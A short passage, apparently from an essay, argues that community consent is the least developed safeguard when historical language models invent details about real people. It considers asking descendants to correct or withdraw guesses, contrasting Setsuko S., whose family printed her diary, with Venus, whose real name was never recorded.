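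Community consent is the least developed safeguard. Sui and colleagues had permission from the ARTFL Project, which curated the collection. Polay and colleagues want developers to design historical models with archivists and historians. Neither arrangement gives descendants a say in what a model invents about their relatives.

A project could ask families or local communities before it publishes a guess, and let them correct or withdraw it. That would be possible for someone like Setsuko S., whose family printed her diary. For Venus, whose real name nobody recorded, there may be no family to ask, so the writer has to decide whether to leave the gap unfilled.
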